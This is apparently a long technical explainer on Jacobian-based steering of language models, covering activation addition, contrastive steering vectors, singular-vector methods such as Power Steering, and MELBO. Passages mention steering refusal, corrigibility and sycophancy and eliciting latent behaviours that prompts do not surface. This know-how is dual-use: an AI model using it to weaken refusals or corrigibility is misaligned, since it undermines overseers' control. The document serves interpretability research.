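# Jacobian-based steering of language models

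## Background: layers, activation addition and the Jacobian

Jacobian-based steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes while the model runs. Like other kinds of steering, it leaves the trained weights unchanged and alters activations, the vectors a model computes between its input and its next word. It differs from other kinds in its use of Jacobians. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one layer's activation changes a later layer or the output, and these methods use it to decide which direction to push the activation, how hard, and at which layer.

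The standard way to steer a language model adds the same vector every time, regardless of what the later layers do with it, and adding too large a vector degrades the text. A method that takes the later layers into account should produce the same change in behaviour with less damage to the text. Saying that such a method "respects the model's internal dynamics" is ambiguous, because the phrase covers at least three different properties, and a Jacobian has little to do with one of them.

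### From tokens to logits

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used in some early steering experiments, this vector has 1,600 entries. A stack of layers then transforms it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) describes each layer as computing something from the current vector and adding the result back to it, a description that much steering research uses. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this sum the residual stream.

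In a transformer, the architecture behind the models discussed here, each layer makes two such additions. Attention comes first and brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. If hₖ is the activation that enters layer k, then

m = hₖ + Attention(Norm(hₖ))

hₖ₊₁ = m + MLP(Norm(m))

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix, the unembedding, and gets one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against any other token by about 2.7.

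Intervening on an activation means pausing this computation between two layers, changing the vector, and running the remaining layers on the new one. An added vector affects the output in two ways. Part of it reaches the unembedding directly, because information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. The added vector also changes the input to every later layer, which changes what those layers add to the stream, and attention spreads the difference to later tokens. The direct effect is easy to compute, but the indirect effect depends on how the later layers respond, which a Jacobian approximates.

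### Activation addition

The simplest intervention is activation addition:

h′ = h + αv

Activation addition replaces h with h + αv, where h is the model's activation at some layer, v is a fixed steering vector and the number α sets the strength. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) calls this the classical recipe, and most newer methods are described by how they differ from it.

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes v from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Its method, ActAdd, runs both prompts through the model, for example "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens. It records the activations entering a chosen layer and subtracts those for "Hate" from those for "Love". It then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the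 unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

One pair is a noisy sample, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over many pairs:

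v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, such as agreeing to a shutdown or flattering the user, and the other ends with the letter of the other answer. CAA records the activation at that final letter in each copy. The two prompts differ in only one token, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. During generation, CAA adds v at every position after the user's prompt.

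The formula does not specify a layer, so researchers try them all. Turner and colleagues added a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers of GPT-2-XL, which has 48. It had an effect even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and weakened after that. At layer 6, over 90 per cent of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version, with similar peaks for all seven behaviours they tested. They also found that the activations for the two kinds of answer separated about a third of the way through the layers, and that for refusal this happened quite suddenly at layer 10. This may partly explain why steering at an early layer might not work for a behaviour such as refusal, but it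 does not predict the best layer. The wedding result suggests that a topic is available at much earlier layers.

The strength α is no better determined, and it has no natural unit because activations differ in size from layer to layer. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) sets α relative to the average length of an activation, and reports that the added vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself. The effect of a given α also varies between behaviours. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour at multipliers of −1, 0 and +1. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), it rose from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, it was 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so steering in either direction lowered it.

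*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) attributes part of the problem to using a fixed addition regardless of how much of the behaviour an activation already contains. Too large an α also breaks the text. In a small example from Subramani's *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), weak steering left "the taste is excellent!" unchanged, stronger steering produced "the taste is bitter and bitter", and still stronger steering produced only a loop of the same words.

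### The Jacobian and its singular vectors

Let F stand for everything the model does between layer s and some later layer t, so that hₜ = F(hₛ). The Jacobian J of F is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂Fᵢ/∂hⱼ, the rate at which the i-th number of the later activation changes as the j-th number of the earlier one does. For a small push δ,

F(h + δ) ≈ F(h) + Jδ

If the layers in between added the same thing whatever their input, J would be the identity matrix, and a vector added at the earlier layer would reach the later layer unchanged. In a real model, J is the identity plus a term for how the layers' additions change with their input.

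Which way does a matrix like this push hardest? The singular value decomposition, J = UΣVᵀ, answers that. It supplies a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … (the right singular vectors), and J turns each of them into its own output direction uᵢ, stretched by a factor σᵢ:

Jvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

The first right singular vector of J, v₁, is the push that has the largest effect downstream for its size. For example, if J has rows (0, 3) and (0.5, 0), the push (0, 1) arrives as (3, 0) and the push (1, 0) arrives as (0, 0.5). Here v₁ is (0, 1), and its singular value is 3, six times the other singular value, 0.5. J also changes the direction of the push, which is typical, so a vector added at one layer may not resemble the change it produces ten layers later.

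Writing out J takes a lot of computation. For GPT-2-XL, the matrix for a single token has 2.56 million entries, and ordinary backpropagation yields one row at a time. But finding v₁ doesn't require the whole matrix. Multiplying a vector by JᵀJ scales its component along each vᵢ by σᵢ². *JIVE* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses this to pick out high-gain directions. In the example above, each multiplication scales the two components by 9 and 0.25, so after a few rounds the vector lies almost entirely along v₁.

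J is a derivative at a particular activation, so it changes with the prompt. Researchers also differ on which tokens to include. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) treats depth as time, holds every token but the last one fixed, and differentiates the map that takes the last token's activation from one layer to the next. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, links vocabulary words to directions in a middle layer. It uses an average over many prompts and positions and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, counts the effect of a change on all later tokens as well. A finding about one of these matrices may not hold for the other.

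When the output is a single number, the Jacobian has only one row, the gradient. Steering by gradients is older than activation addition. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), a small classifier scores the text for an attribute such as positive sentiment. Before each new token, a backward pass computes how that score would change with the keys and values that attention stores for earlier tokens. PPLM moves the stored vectors a step in the direction that raises the score, typically repeats this 3 to 10 times, and then samples the token. The backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together, so PPLM is arguably already Jacobian-based steering. But a gradient gives only the direction that raises one chosen score fastest, while a full layer-to-layer Jacobian needs no score and covers every direction at the later layer.

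### Three ways to respect a model's dynamics

Jacobian-based steering can mean pushing activations in directions to which the later layers respond strongly. Mack (2024) argues in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* that if a vector has an unusually large downstream effect for its size, the later layers must be using that direction for something. He observes that random vectors of the same length typically either leave the original answer unchanged or rephrase it in an uninteresting way. In a linear approximation, the directions with the largest downstream effect are the right singular vectors of the Jacobian with the largest singular values.

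Accounting for propagation means predicting how later layers will transform a change to the activation, and choosing the change accordingly. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that many methods add to or rotate the activation at each layer independently and ignore how the disturbance propagates.

Naturalness means keeping the steered activation close to activations that the model produces by itself. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) shows how steering in a straight line can fail at this. A model's activations for the days of the week lie along a curved surface. Moving an activation along that surface shifted the output from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, but moving it in a straight line took it off the surface,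 and probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

The naturalness of a steered activation has to be a matter of degree. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, for a realistically initialised model, adding a random steering vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces, and argues that the same holds after training. There are only countably many prompts but a continuum of possible activations, so a randomly chosen activation will almost surely differ from every activation a prompt produces, even if it is extremely close to one. The effect on the generated text depends on how close it is, which the theorem does not determine.

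None of these properties implies another. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 1) is the most responsive direction, but J does not show whether any prompt ever moves an activation that way. Mack writes that his criterion has "no obvious bias towards in-distribution features", and he considers this an advantage because he wants to find behaviour that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Responsiveness does not guarantee propagation either, because a push can have a large but wrong effect.

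Skifstad and colleagues take the feature they want to control from a difference of means, much as CAA does, and use the Jacobians to compute the push at each layer. That feature may well lie along a direction that the later layers damp, in which case the controller has to push harder or accept a smaller change in the feature. Their objective penalises large pushes and missed targets. Small pushes probably help keep activations plausible, but no term in the objective measures plausibility.

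Steered activations can be kept natural without using derivatives of the layers. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* passes each steered activation through a diffusion model of activations, which moves it back towards those the language model normally produces. The repaired activation could still differ from the unsteered one only in ways that don't affect the later layers' output.

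Fluency plausibly depends most on how closely an activation resembles those that text produces. A Jacobian describes what the layers do with an activation, but it is equally well defined at one that no text would ever produce. In the PPLM paper, Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked gradient steps soon lead to unrealistic text. They therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the unmodified model's output probabilities, and blended the steered and unsteered probabilities when sampling. Both restraints come from the original model's predictions, not from the derivatives of the attribute score. The mathematics does not imply that later Jacobian methods will preserve fluency better than activation addition, so this has to be measured.

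### A short history

Derivatives were used to control text before fixed vectors were. PPLM appeared in December 2019, and in the same year Subramani and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to find vectors that made a frozen recurrent network reproduce a chosen sentence. By Subramani's account, they coined the term "steering vector" in their 2022 follow-up on transformers. ActAdd and CAA, both from 2023, need only forward passes and no optimisation. Mack returned to optimisation in 2024 with MELBO, which searches for a vector at an early layer that changes a later layer as much as possible. When asked about using the first singular vector of the Jacobian instead, Mack replied that he had not tried it and suspected that full gradient descent was necessary, because the leading eigenvectors of his objective's matrix of second derivatives had done nothing interesting in a 1.8-billion-parameter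 model. If he took those derivatives at zero, he had in fact tried it, because for a sum of squared changes that matrix is 2JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of J. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computed a variant of the Jacobian on the phrase "The Golden Gate" and used it to steer unrelated sentences towards the bridge. Most of the rest dates from 2026. Skifstad and colleagues published Activation-LQR, or A-LQR, which plans a correction at every layer, and *FishBack* (2026) used the Jacobian to measure a push by how much it changes the output probabilities. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ayyub and Strand tested the singular-vector method under the name Power Steering and found it close to MELBO in effect with a fraction of the computation. Gurnee and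 colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

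## How a change in one layer reaches later layers

A steering method that adds a small vector δ at layer 10 usually aims to change something later in the model, such as the score of a word or the strength of a feature at layer 20. The layers in between stretch, shrink and rotate δ. Their Jacobians predict the resulting change at the later layer, and the same matrices can be used in reverse to find the δ that produces a chosen change. Both calculations are exact only when δ is infinitely small. Their value for steering depends on how accurate they remain for larger vectors, and on whether a Jacobian computed on one prompt works for another.

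### The propagation rule

Let φₖ be the map from the last token's activation entering layer k to its activation entering layer k+1, with the earlier tokens held fixed, and let Aₖ be the Jacobian of φₖ. A small change δ at layer k becomes approximately Aₖδ at layer k+1. That is the change the next layer receives, and it turns it into Aₖ₊₁Aₖδ. From layer s to layer t, then,

change at layer t ≈ Jδ, where J = Aₜ₋₁ ⋯ Aₛ₊₁Aₛ

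This is the chain rule from calculus. The matrix of the earliest layer stands on the right because it acts first.

Each Aₖ has the form I + Bₖ, where Bₖ describes how the layer's own addition responds to the push. For two layers,

(I + B₂)(I + B₁) = I + B₁ + B₂ + B₂B₁

The first term is the original push. B₁ and B₂ are the two layers' responses to that push, and B₂B₁ is the second layer's response to the first layer's response. Ten layers give 1,024 such terms, so small responses can add up to a large distortion. If no layer's response is longer than a tenth of the push it receives, a layer can stretch one direction at most 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times as much as another. Over 20 layers, the ratio can reach about 55. *FishBack* derives a bound of this kind but treats it only as an upper limit, because one layer's distortion can cancel another's.

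*FishBack* finds Jv for a vector v without writing out J by running the remaining layers twice, on h + εv and h − εv with ε = 0.0001, and dividing the difference between the results by 2ε. One backward pass through the same layers gives Jᵀu for any vector u at the later layer.

### The smallest push that produces a given change

Steering needs a target, and the simplest target is a single number read off the later activation, wᵀhₜ, for some fixed direction w. If w is the difference between two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, for example, this number is the gap between their logits, apart from the effect of the model's final normalisation. A push δ changes the readout by approximately

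wᵀJδ = gᵀδ, where g = Jᵀw

The vector g is w carried back to the earlier layer, or equivalently the gradient of the readout with respect to the earlier activation.

Many pushes change the readout by the same amount Δ. Given one of them, adding any vector perpendicular to g gives another, since the perpendicular part has no first-order effect on the readout. But the shortest push has no perpendicular part, because that part adds length and achieves nothing. It therefore lies along g, and scaling it so that gᵀδ = Δ gives

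δ = Δg/‖g‖²

with length |Δ|/‖g‖. Skifstad and colleagues use the same argument to prove the special case in which the push and the readout are at the same layer, where J is the identity and g is simply w.

For example, if a model has two-dimensional activations and J = diag(4, 0.5), the layers in between multiply the first coordinate by 4 and halve the second. If w = (1, 1), the readout is the sum of the two later coordinates. Then g = (4, 0.5) and ‖g‖² = 16.25, so the smallest push that raises the readout by Δ = 1 is about (0.246, 0.031), with a length of about 0.25. A push along (0, 1) needs length 2 to do the same, about eight times as much, because the layers halve it.

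If we ignored the layers in between and treated J as the identity, the formula would give (0.5, 0.5), which raises the readout by 2.25 instead of 1. Most of that error is in the strength. Scaled down to (0.222, 0.222), the same direction raises the readout by 1, and its length of 0.31 is only about a quarter longer than necessary. Activation addition already involves trying several strengths, so in a case like this one a Jacobian would mostly save some trial and error. The Jacobian matters much more when the fixed vector points along something like (0, 1), because that direction is inefficient at any strength.

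A push along (1, 0), the direction that J amplifies most, needs a length of 0.25 here, which is almost optimal because of the choice of w. If w were (0, 1), a push along (1, 0) would have a large effect on the later layer and none on the readout.

### The push that disturbs the later layer least

The smallest push arrives at the later layer as about (0.985, 0.015), so nearly all of the change is in the first coordinate, although the readout counts both equally. By the smallest-push formula with J as the identity, the shortest change at the later layer that raises the readout just as much is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 instead of 0.98. To produce that change, we apply the inverse of J, which gives a push of (0.5/4, 0.5/0.5) = (0.125, 1) at the earlier layer. This push is four times as long as the smallest one and points about 76 degrees away from it.

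| Push at the earlier layer | Its length | Change at the later layer | Length of that change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest push, (0.246, 0.031) | 0.25 | (0.985, 0.015) | 0.98 |
| Along w, (0.222, 0.222) | 0.31 | (0.889, 0.111) | 0.90 |
| Least disturbance, (0.125, 1) | 1.01 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| Along (0, 1), (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

All four pushes raise the readout by 1, so minimizing the push and minimizing the change it causes downstream are different aims. Designing a steering method requires choosing one or compromising between them. A small push makes sense if the main worry is that the edited activation will be unlike anything the model normally produces, while a small downstream change makes sense if the worry is side effects on the rest of the computation.

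Length at the later layer is only a rough measure of side effects, because some changes there barely affect the next word. *FishBack* measures disturbance by how far the next-token probabilities move. It uses the matrix G = JᵀHJ, where H (the Fisher information of the softmax) gives more weight to changes that alter those probabilities more, and its least-disturbing push is

δ = Δ G⁻¹g/(gᵀG⁻¹g)

with a pseudoinverse or a small correction where G has no inverse. Setting H to the identity gives (0.125, 1) again. But suppose that a change in the second later coordinate counts for only a hundredth as much as the same change in the first. The least-disturbing push is then about (0.002, 1.98), which is almost exactly the push along (0, 1) that looked so wasteful before.

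How much the choice matters depends on both J and the target. With w = (1, 0), g lies along a single right singular vector, and the two aims give the same push. With w = (1, 1), the smallest push causes 1.9 times the minimum disturbance, measured by squared length. With w = (1, 8), where g = (4, 4), it causes 16.5 times the minimum. *FishBack* gives an upper bound of (a + b)²/(4ab) on this ratio, where a and b are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. Here they are 0.25 and 16, so 16.5 is the worst case for this J.

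In real models, the two directions can differ greatly. *FishBack* reports the median cosine between g and the least-disturbing direction for three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". In GPT-2 Small, the cosine rose from 0.13 at layer 3 to 0.45 at layer 11. A push whose cosine with g is c has to be 1/c times as long as the smallest push, so the least-disturbing push at layer 3 would be nearly eight times as long. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the cosines were between 0.68 and 0.87, so the least-disturbing push would be at most about 1.5 times as long. The results for the small and large models are not fully comparable, because the calculation for the large ones used a low-rank approximation of G.

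The pure least-disturbance direction was impractical in some cases because reaching the target along it took very large steps. *FishBack* therefore fixes the step's cosine with g at 0.3 for GPT-2 Small and 0.5 for the larger models, and uses the least-disturbance direction only to choose the rest of the step. A step with cosine c must be 1/c times as long as the smallest step with the same first-order effect on the readout, so these steps are 3.3 and 2 times as long, respectively.

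### Whether one Jacobian can serve many prompts

The Jacobian changes with the prompt and with every new token, and recomputing it each time takes a lot of computation. Skifstad and colleagues instead compute one Jacobian per layer in advance, at the average activation of a set of example prompts, and reuse it throughout generation. This works only if a layer's Jacobians are similar at the different activations that ordinary prompts produce.

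To test this, they sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and compared them in pairs. Each Jacobian J = UΣVᵀ covers one layer and only the last token. The comparison keeps the m largest singular values of each matrix and the matching left singular vectors, which are the output directions in which the layer's response is strongest. For two Jacobians W and X, the similarity score is

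sim(W, X) = ‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ U_X Σ_X‖∗ / (‖Σ_W‖ ‖Σ_X‖)

The numerator is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and each norm in the denominator is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the dominant output directions coincide and have proportional strengths.

For arbitrary prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in intermediate layers. For prompts about a single concept, "cloud", the scores varied less across layers and were around 0.5 in the intermediate ones. Skifstad and colleagues included random orthogonal matrices as a baseline for chance alignment. They also found that a few large singular values dominate each Jacobian and that the singular value profile is similar across prompts. They reported the same pattern in Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B.

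If m is 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two strongest output directions, up to sign, so 0.8 corresponds to 37 degrees and 0.5 to 60 degrees. For larger m, it combines several such angles, weighted by the singular values. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a reused Jacobian is 80 per cent accurate. Jacobians with these scores are clearly related, but at 0.5 they are hardly interchangeable. The similarity is weakest in the intermediate layers, which is also where Panickssery and colleagues found that activation addition worked best in Llama 2.

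A more basic problem with using the score to justify reuse is that its formula contains U and Σ but not V. It therefore compares the output directions of a layer's response but not the input directions that produce it, and choosing a push depends on the input directions. In the two-dimensional example, compare J = diag(4, 0.5) with a matrix J′ that has rows (0, 4) and (0.5, 0). Both have the same output directions and singular values, so the score is a perfect 1, but J′ amplifies the second input coordinate instead of the first. The smallest push that raises the readout by 1 under J, (0.246, 0.031), would raise it by only 0.25 under J′.

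Such a complete swap is unlikely in a real layer. The weights and the identity part of the Jacobian are the same for every prompt, so the input directions are probably related across prompts too, but the score doesn't measure how closely. Because the score divides out the overall size of each matrix, J and 2J have a similarity of 1, even though a push calculated from J would have twice the intended effect under 2J. The score also compares single layers, while steering across ten layers uses a product of ten matrices, in which the mismatches can accumulate.

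A more direct test would use the Jacobian from one activation to predict the change at another, then compare the prediction with the actual change. Skifstad and colleagues calculated errors of this kind by linearising around one prompt's activations and measuring the linear prediction's error when the model ran on another prompt. They used these errors to estimate a bound on how far their controller can stray from its targets, but did not report them as a fraction of the predicted change. The errors increased for jailbreak prompts and for unusual combinations, such as steering a Japanese prompt towards activations from a prompt about code. Jacobians were also less similar between code and Japanese prompts than within either group, though still noticeably aligned.

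*FishBack* offers some evidence that a Jacobian can be reused over a shorter range. For its 8-billion-parameter models, it estimates a low-rank version of G once per prompt and keeps the Jacobian in it fixed for all 30 steering steps. Recomputing this Jacobian at every step took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results, apparently because each new estimate added noise. But the prompt stays the same throughout, and only the estimate of side effects uses the old Jacobian, since the method recalculates g at every step with a new backward pass.

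These results support reusing a Jacobian as a rough guide within one layer and one kind of text, preferably in a method that measures and corrects errors as it runs. They give much less support to calculating an exact change to the activations from one prompt and applying it to any other.

### How large a push can be

Even with the right Jacobian for the prompt, the prediction gets worse as the push grows. The error is the remainder,

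r(δ) = F(h + δ) − F(h) − Jδ

where F is again the map from the earlier layer to the later one. If F is smooth, then near h

‖r(δ)‖ ≤ ½L‖δ‖²

where L limits how quickly the Jacobian changes as the activation moves. Doubling the push doubles the predicted change but can quadruple the error, so the error as a share of the prediction can grow in proportion to the push.

Suppose the layers in the example actually turn a first coordinate of x into 4x − 2x². The Jacobian at zero is still diag(4, 0.5), and L is 4. The smallest push for Δ = 1 now raises the readout by 0.88, a shortfall of 12 per cent. Doubling the push for Δ = 2 raises the readout by 1.52, and doubling it again for Δ = 4 raises it by only 2.06, so the shortfall grows to 24 and then 48 per cent. The least-disturbing push for Δ = 1 is four times as long as the smallest one, but it falls short by only 3 per cent because it barely changes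 the first coordinate, the only one with a curved response. The error in the linear prediction therefore depends on the direction of the push as well as its length.

The normalisation step before attention and the MLP is one source of curvature in every transformer. If an activation has length 1 and we add a perpendicular push of length a, a linear approximation predicts that the normalised vector moves by a in the direction of the push. It actually moves by a/√(1 + a²). The difference is negligible for a push a tenth as long as the activation. For a push as long as the activation, the movement is 0.71 instead of 1, and for one twice as long it is 0.89 instead of 2. Activation addition often uses vectors this long, so the difference matters in practice. The residual stream still carries the full push forward, but the push that attention and the MLP receive levels off.

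Real models can also respond far more than their derivatives suggest. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies activation plateaus, which are regions around ordinary activations where small changes have little effect on later layers. Its experiments rotate the activation at an early layer, usually layer 2, towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measure the response at the second-to-last layer. The "plateau-breaking angle" is the smallest rotation for which the response exceeds a set threshold. A smaller angle means the model is more sensitive to that direction.

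A Jacobian computed on a plateau gives the slope there but contains no information about where the plateau ends. Suppose a readout rises by 0.1 per unit of push on the plateau and jumps by 1 at a distance of 1. To raise the readout by Δ = 1, the smallest-push formula would give a push of length 10, when a push slightly longer than 1 would have been enough. Plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the change and the measurement. This is compatible with the finding that single layers are roughly linear, because many slight departures from linearity in successive layers can add up to a sharp threshold.

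*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports similar behaviour in earlier experiments, which gradually changed the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another and recorded how the output changed. In trained models, the output stays nearly constant within large regions and changes quickly at their boundaries, and dissimilar prompts lie in different regions. Models with random weights have no such regions, and the boundaries sharpen with more training and larger model size. Moving from one prompt to another typically crosses only one boundary but switches hundreds or thousands of gates inside the MLPs on or off. The network therefore stops being exactly linear almost immediately, but most of these switches have little effect on the output. The important limit for steering is the distance to the next boundary, which a derivative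 taken in the middle of a region does not give.

A test on ordinary prompt changes shows that linear predictions can be very inaccurate over a long stretch of layers. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly and tests whether its errors after a rewording can be predicted. The linear method computes the gradient of the gap between the logits of the correct answer and each alternative, at one token position halfway through a Qwen model. It then multiplies this gradient by the change in activation that the rewording causes, which is the rule gᵀδ with δ taken from a real prompt. If the predicted change is larger than the gap, the answer should flip.

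The predicted change was almost never larger than the original gap between the logits, even when the answer flipped. The method ranked questions by risk with an AUROC of 0.683. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, so chance is 0.5. Ranking by the original gap alone, without derivatives, gave 0.869. Combining that gap with the size of the change halfway through the model and how much the change grew before the last layer gave 0.907, but measuring the growth requires running the rest of the model, so it isn't a prediction in the same sense. The paper limits its negative result to this approximation and does not conclude that local derivatives are uninformative in general. Rewording a prompt changes the activations of many tokens, and a gradient at a single position leaves most of them out.

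A Jacobian can give a useful direction even when it no longer predicts the size of the effect. *FishBack* calculates a radius within which its estimate of the change in the output probabilities is guaranteed to be accurate to within a chosen fraction. It then tests pushes well outside this radius in small synthetic models, where the best direction can be computed exactly. In the three model sizes tested, the typical push was 82, 288 and 1,183 times as long as the radius, but the median cosine between the calculated and exact directions was still at least 0.997.

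The radius depends on worst-case estimates, so exceeding it a thousandfold may mostly mean that the guarantee is cautious. The results from synthetic models also may not carry over to trained language models, because there is no reason to expect both to have the same plateaus and boundaries. The distinction between direction and size is still useful, because a method can check the size as it goes. For GPT-2 Small, *FishBack* takes up to 30 steps, recalculates the Jacobian after each one and stops when the measured probability reaches its target, so each step relies on the linear prediction only over a short distance.

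Even short steps can move the activation away from those that the model normally produces. The weekday activations from the earlier example form a rough circle, and Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows that steering straight across it gives some probability to tokens that are not days of the week. On a perfect circle, neighbouring days would be 51 degrees apart. Following the tangent at Monday for the length of that arc would leave the activation about a third of the radius outside the circle, so a direction that is right at Monday is poor by Tuesday. Recalculating the Jacobian along the way would show how the output responds at each new point, but not where the circle is. Goodfire finds the circle by fitting a curve to the model's own activations.

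## Steering along the directions a model amplifies most

Power Steering finds the pushes at an earlier layer that change a later layer most relative to their length, so it doesn't need a readout chosen in advance, as the smallest-push formula does. The researcher then adds the pushes one at a time to see how each affects the text. Ayyub described the method in a March 2026 forum post, *Power Steering*, and Ayyub and Strand benchmarked it against other steering methods. The method uses the Jacobian only to choose the vector. During generation it adds a fixed vector, as activation addition does, so it has the same problems with setting a strength and using the same vector in every context.

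### Finding the directions

The researcher picks a source layer, a target layer and a prompt. Ayyub's code adds a single vector to the source layer's activations and measures how the target layer's activations change at every token of the prompt. The Jacobian J of the target activations with respect to the added vector has a column for each number in the vector and a row for each number in each token's target activation. With 100 tokens and 4,096-dimensional activations, J has about 1.7 billion entries.

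Power iteration finds the top right singular vector without writing J out. It starts from a random vector v of length 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Run the model forward with no push, keeping a record of the computation between the two layers.
2. Compute Jv, the first-order response of the target layer to a push along v.
3. Send Jv back through the same layers with a backward pass, which gives JᵀJv.
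4. Divide the result by its length and use it as the new v.

Step 2 requires Jv, but ordinary backpropagation multiplies by Jᵀ, so Ayyub differentiates twice. The first backward pass computes Jᵀu for a placeholder vector u. The inner product of Jᵀu with v is uᵀJv, and the second backward pass differentiates it with respect to u. Because uᵀJv is linear in u, this gradient is Jv for any u. Finite differences, which *FishBack* uses to approximate Jv, also work, and *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses them to steer the image generator Stable Diffusion.

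Each round of Ayyub's simplified code takes one forward pass and three backward passes. He counts three passes per round and runs five rounds, hence the figure of about 15 forward passes per layer pair. That count is rough, but it is far below the 4,096 backward passes needed to build J row by row for the last token alone in the example above.

To find several directions at once, the algorithm starts with a block of perpendicular random vectors and repeatedly multiplies each of them by JᵀJ. Multiplication alone would turn them all towards the top singular vector, so after each round the algorithm makes them perpendicular again by subtracting from each vector its components along the ones before it. The final vectors span roughly the right set of directions, but each may still be a mixture of singular vectors. If Q is the matrix with these vectors as columns, multiplying Q by the eigenvectors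 of QᵀJᵀJQ, which is only a 12 by 12 matrix for 12 vectors, gives estimates of the individual singular vectors.

Ayyub computed the top 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B in about 30 minutes per prompt on eight A100 processors. The 15 passes cover the whole block of vectors, so each pass presumably handles all the vectors as a batch and does more arithmetic than a single forward pass.

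### Why five rounds are enough, and when they are not

Each multiplication by JᵀJ scales a vector's component along vᵢ by σᵢ², so n rounds multiply the ratio of the second component to the first by (σ₂/σ₁)²ⁿ. Five rounds reduce this ratio about a thousandfold if σ₂ is half of σ₁, but less than threefold if σ₂ is 90 per cent of σ₁, and barely at all if it is 99 per cent.

A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has a component along v₁ about 1/64 of its length. If all the other singular values were half of σ₁, five rounds would still bring the vector within 4 degrees of v₁. Ayyub reports convergence in under five rounds for every model and layer pair he tested, which suggests that the leading singular values in these models are well separated.

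Beyond about the fifth vector, the singular values are nearly equal and the individual vectors become noisy. If J stretched v₆ and v₇ by exactly the same amount, it would stretch every combination of them by that amount too, so J would not determine a unique v₆. When the values are merely close, small differences in the random start or the prompt can change which combination the algorithm returns, so someone repeating the experiment may find a different tenth vector. Ayyub adds spare vectors to the block, which helps separate the wanted directions from the rest but cannot separate directions with equal singular values. Some of the vectors that changed behaviour came from this unstable part of the ranking, including the one Ayyub chose for his corrigibility test.

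Because J changes with the activation, *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* recomputes the direction at each active steering step. It runs five rounds at the first step, then two at each later step, starting from the previous direction. Power Steering computes its vectors once, on the original prompt, and keeps them fixed as the model generates text. Within a prompt, the choice of target layer can have little effect on the top vector. For source layer 14 of Qwen3-8B, for example, the vectors computed with target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Vectors that changed the same behaviour from different source layers did not lie in a shared subspace, so a researcher cannot simply reuse one of them at another layer.

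### MELBO and its linear approximation

MELBO, which Mack introduced in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, has the same aim but makes no linear approximation. It looks for a push θ of fixed length R that maximises

Σᵢ (Σⱼ ‖hᵢⱼ(θ) − hᵢⱼ(0)‖ᵖ)^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

where hᵢⱼ(θ) is the target layer's activation at token j of prompt i when the push is θ. A larger p favours vectors that change a few tokens a lot over vectors that change many tokens a little. The exponent q affects how the objective weighs one prompt against another, and with a single prompt it makes no difference to the best θ.

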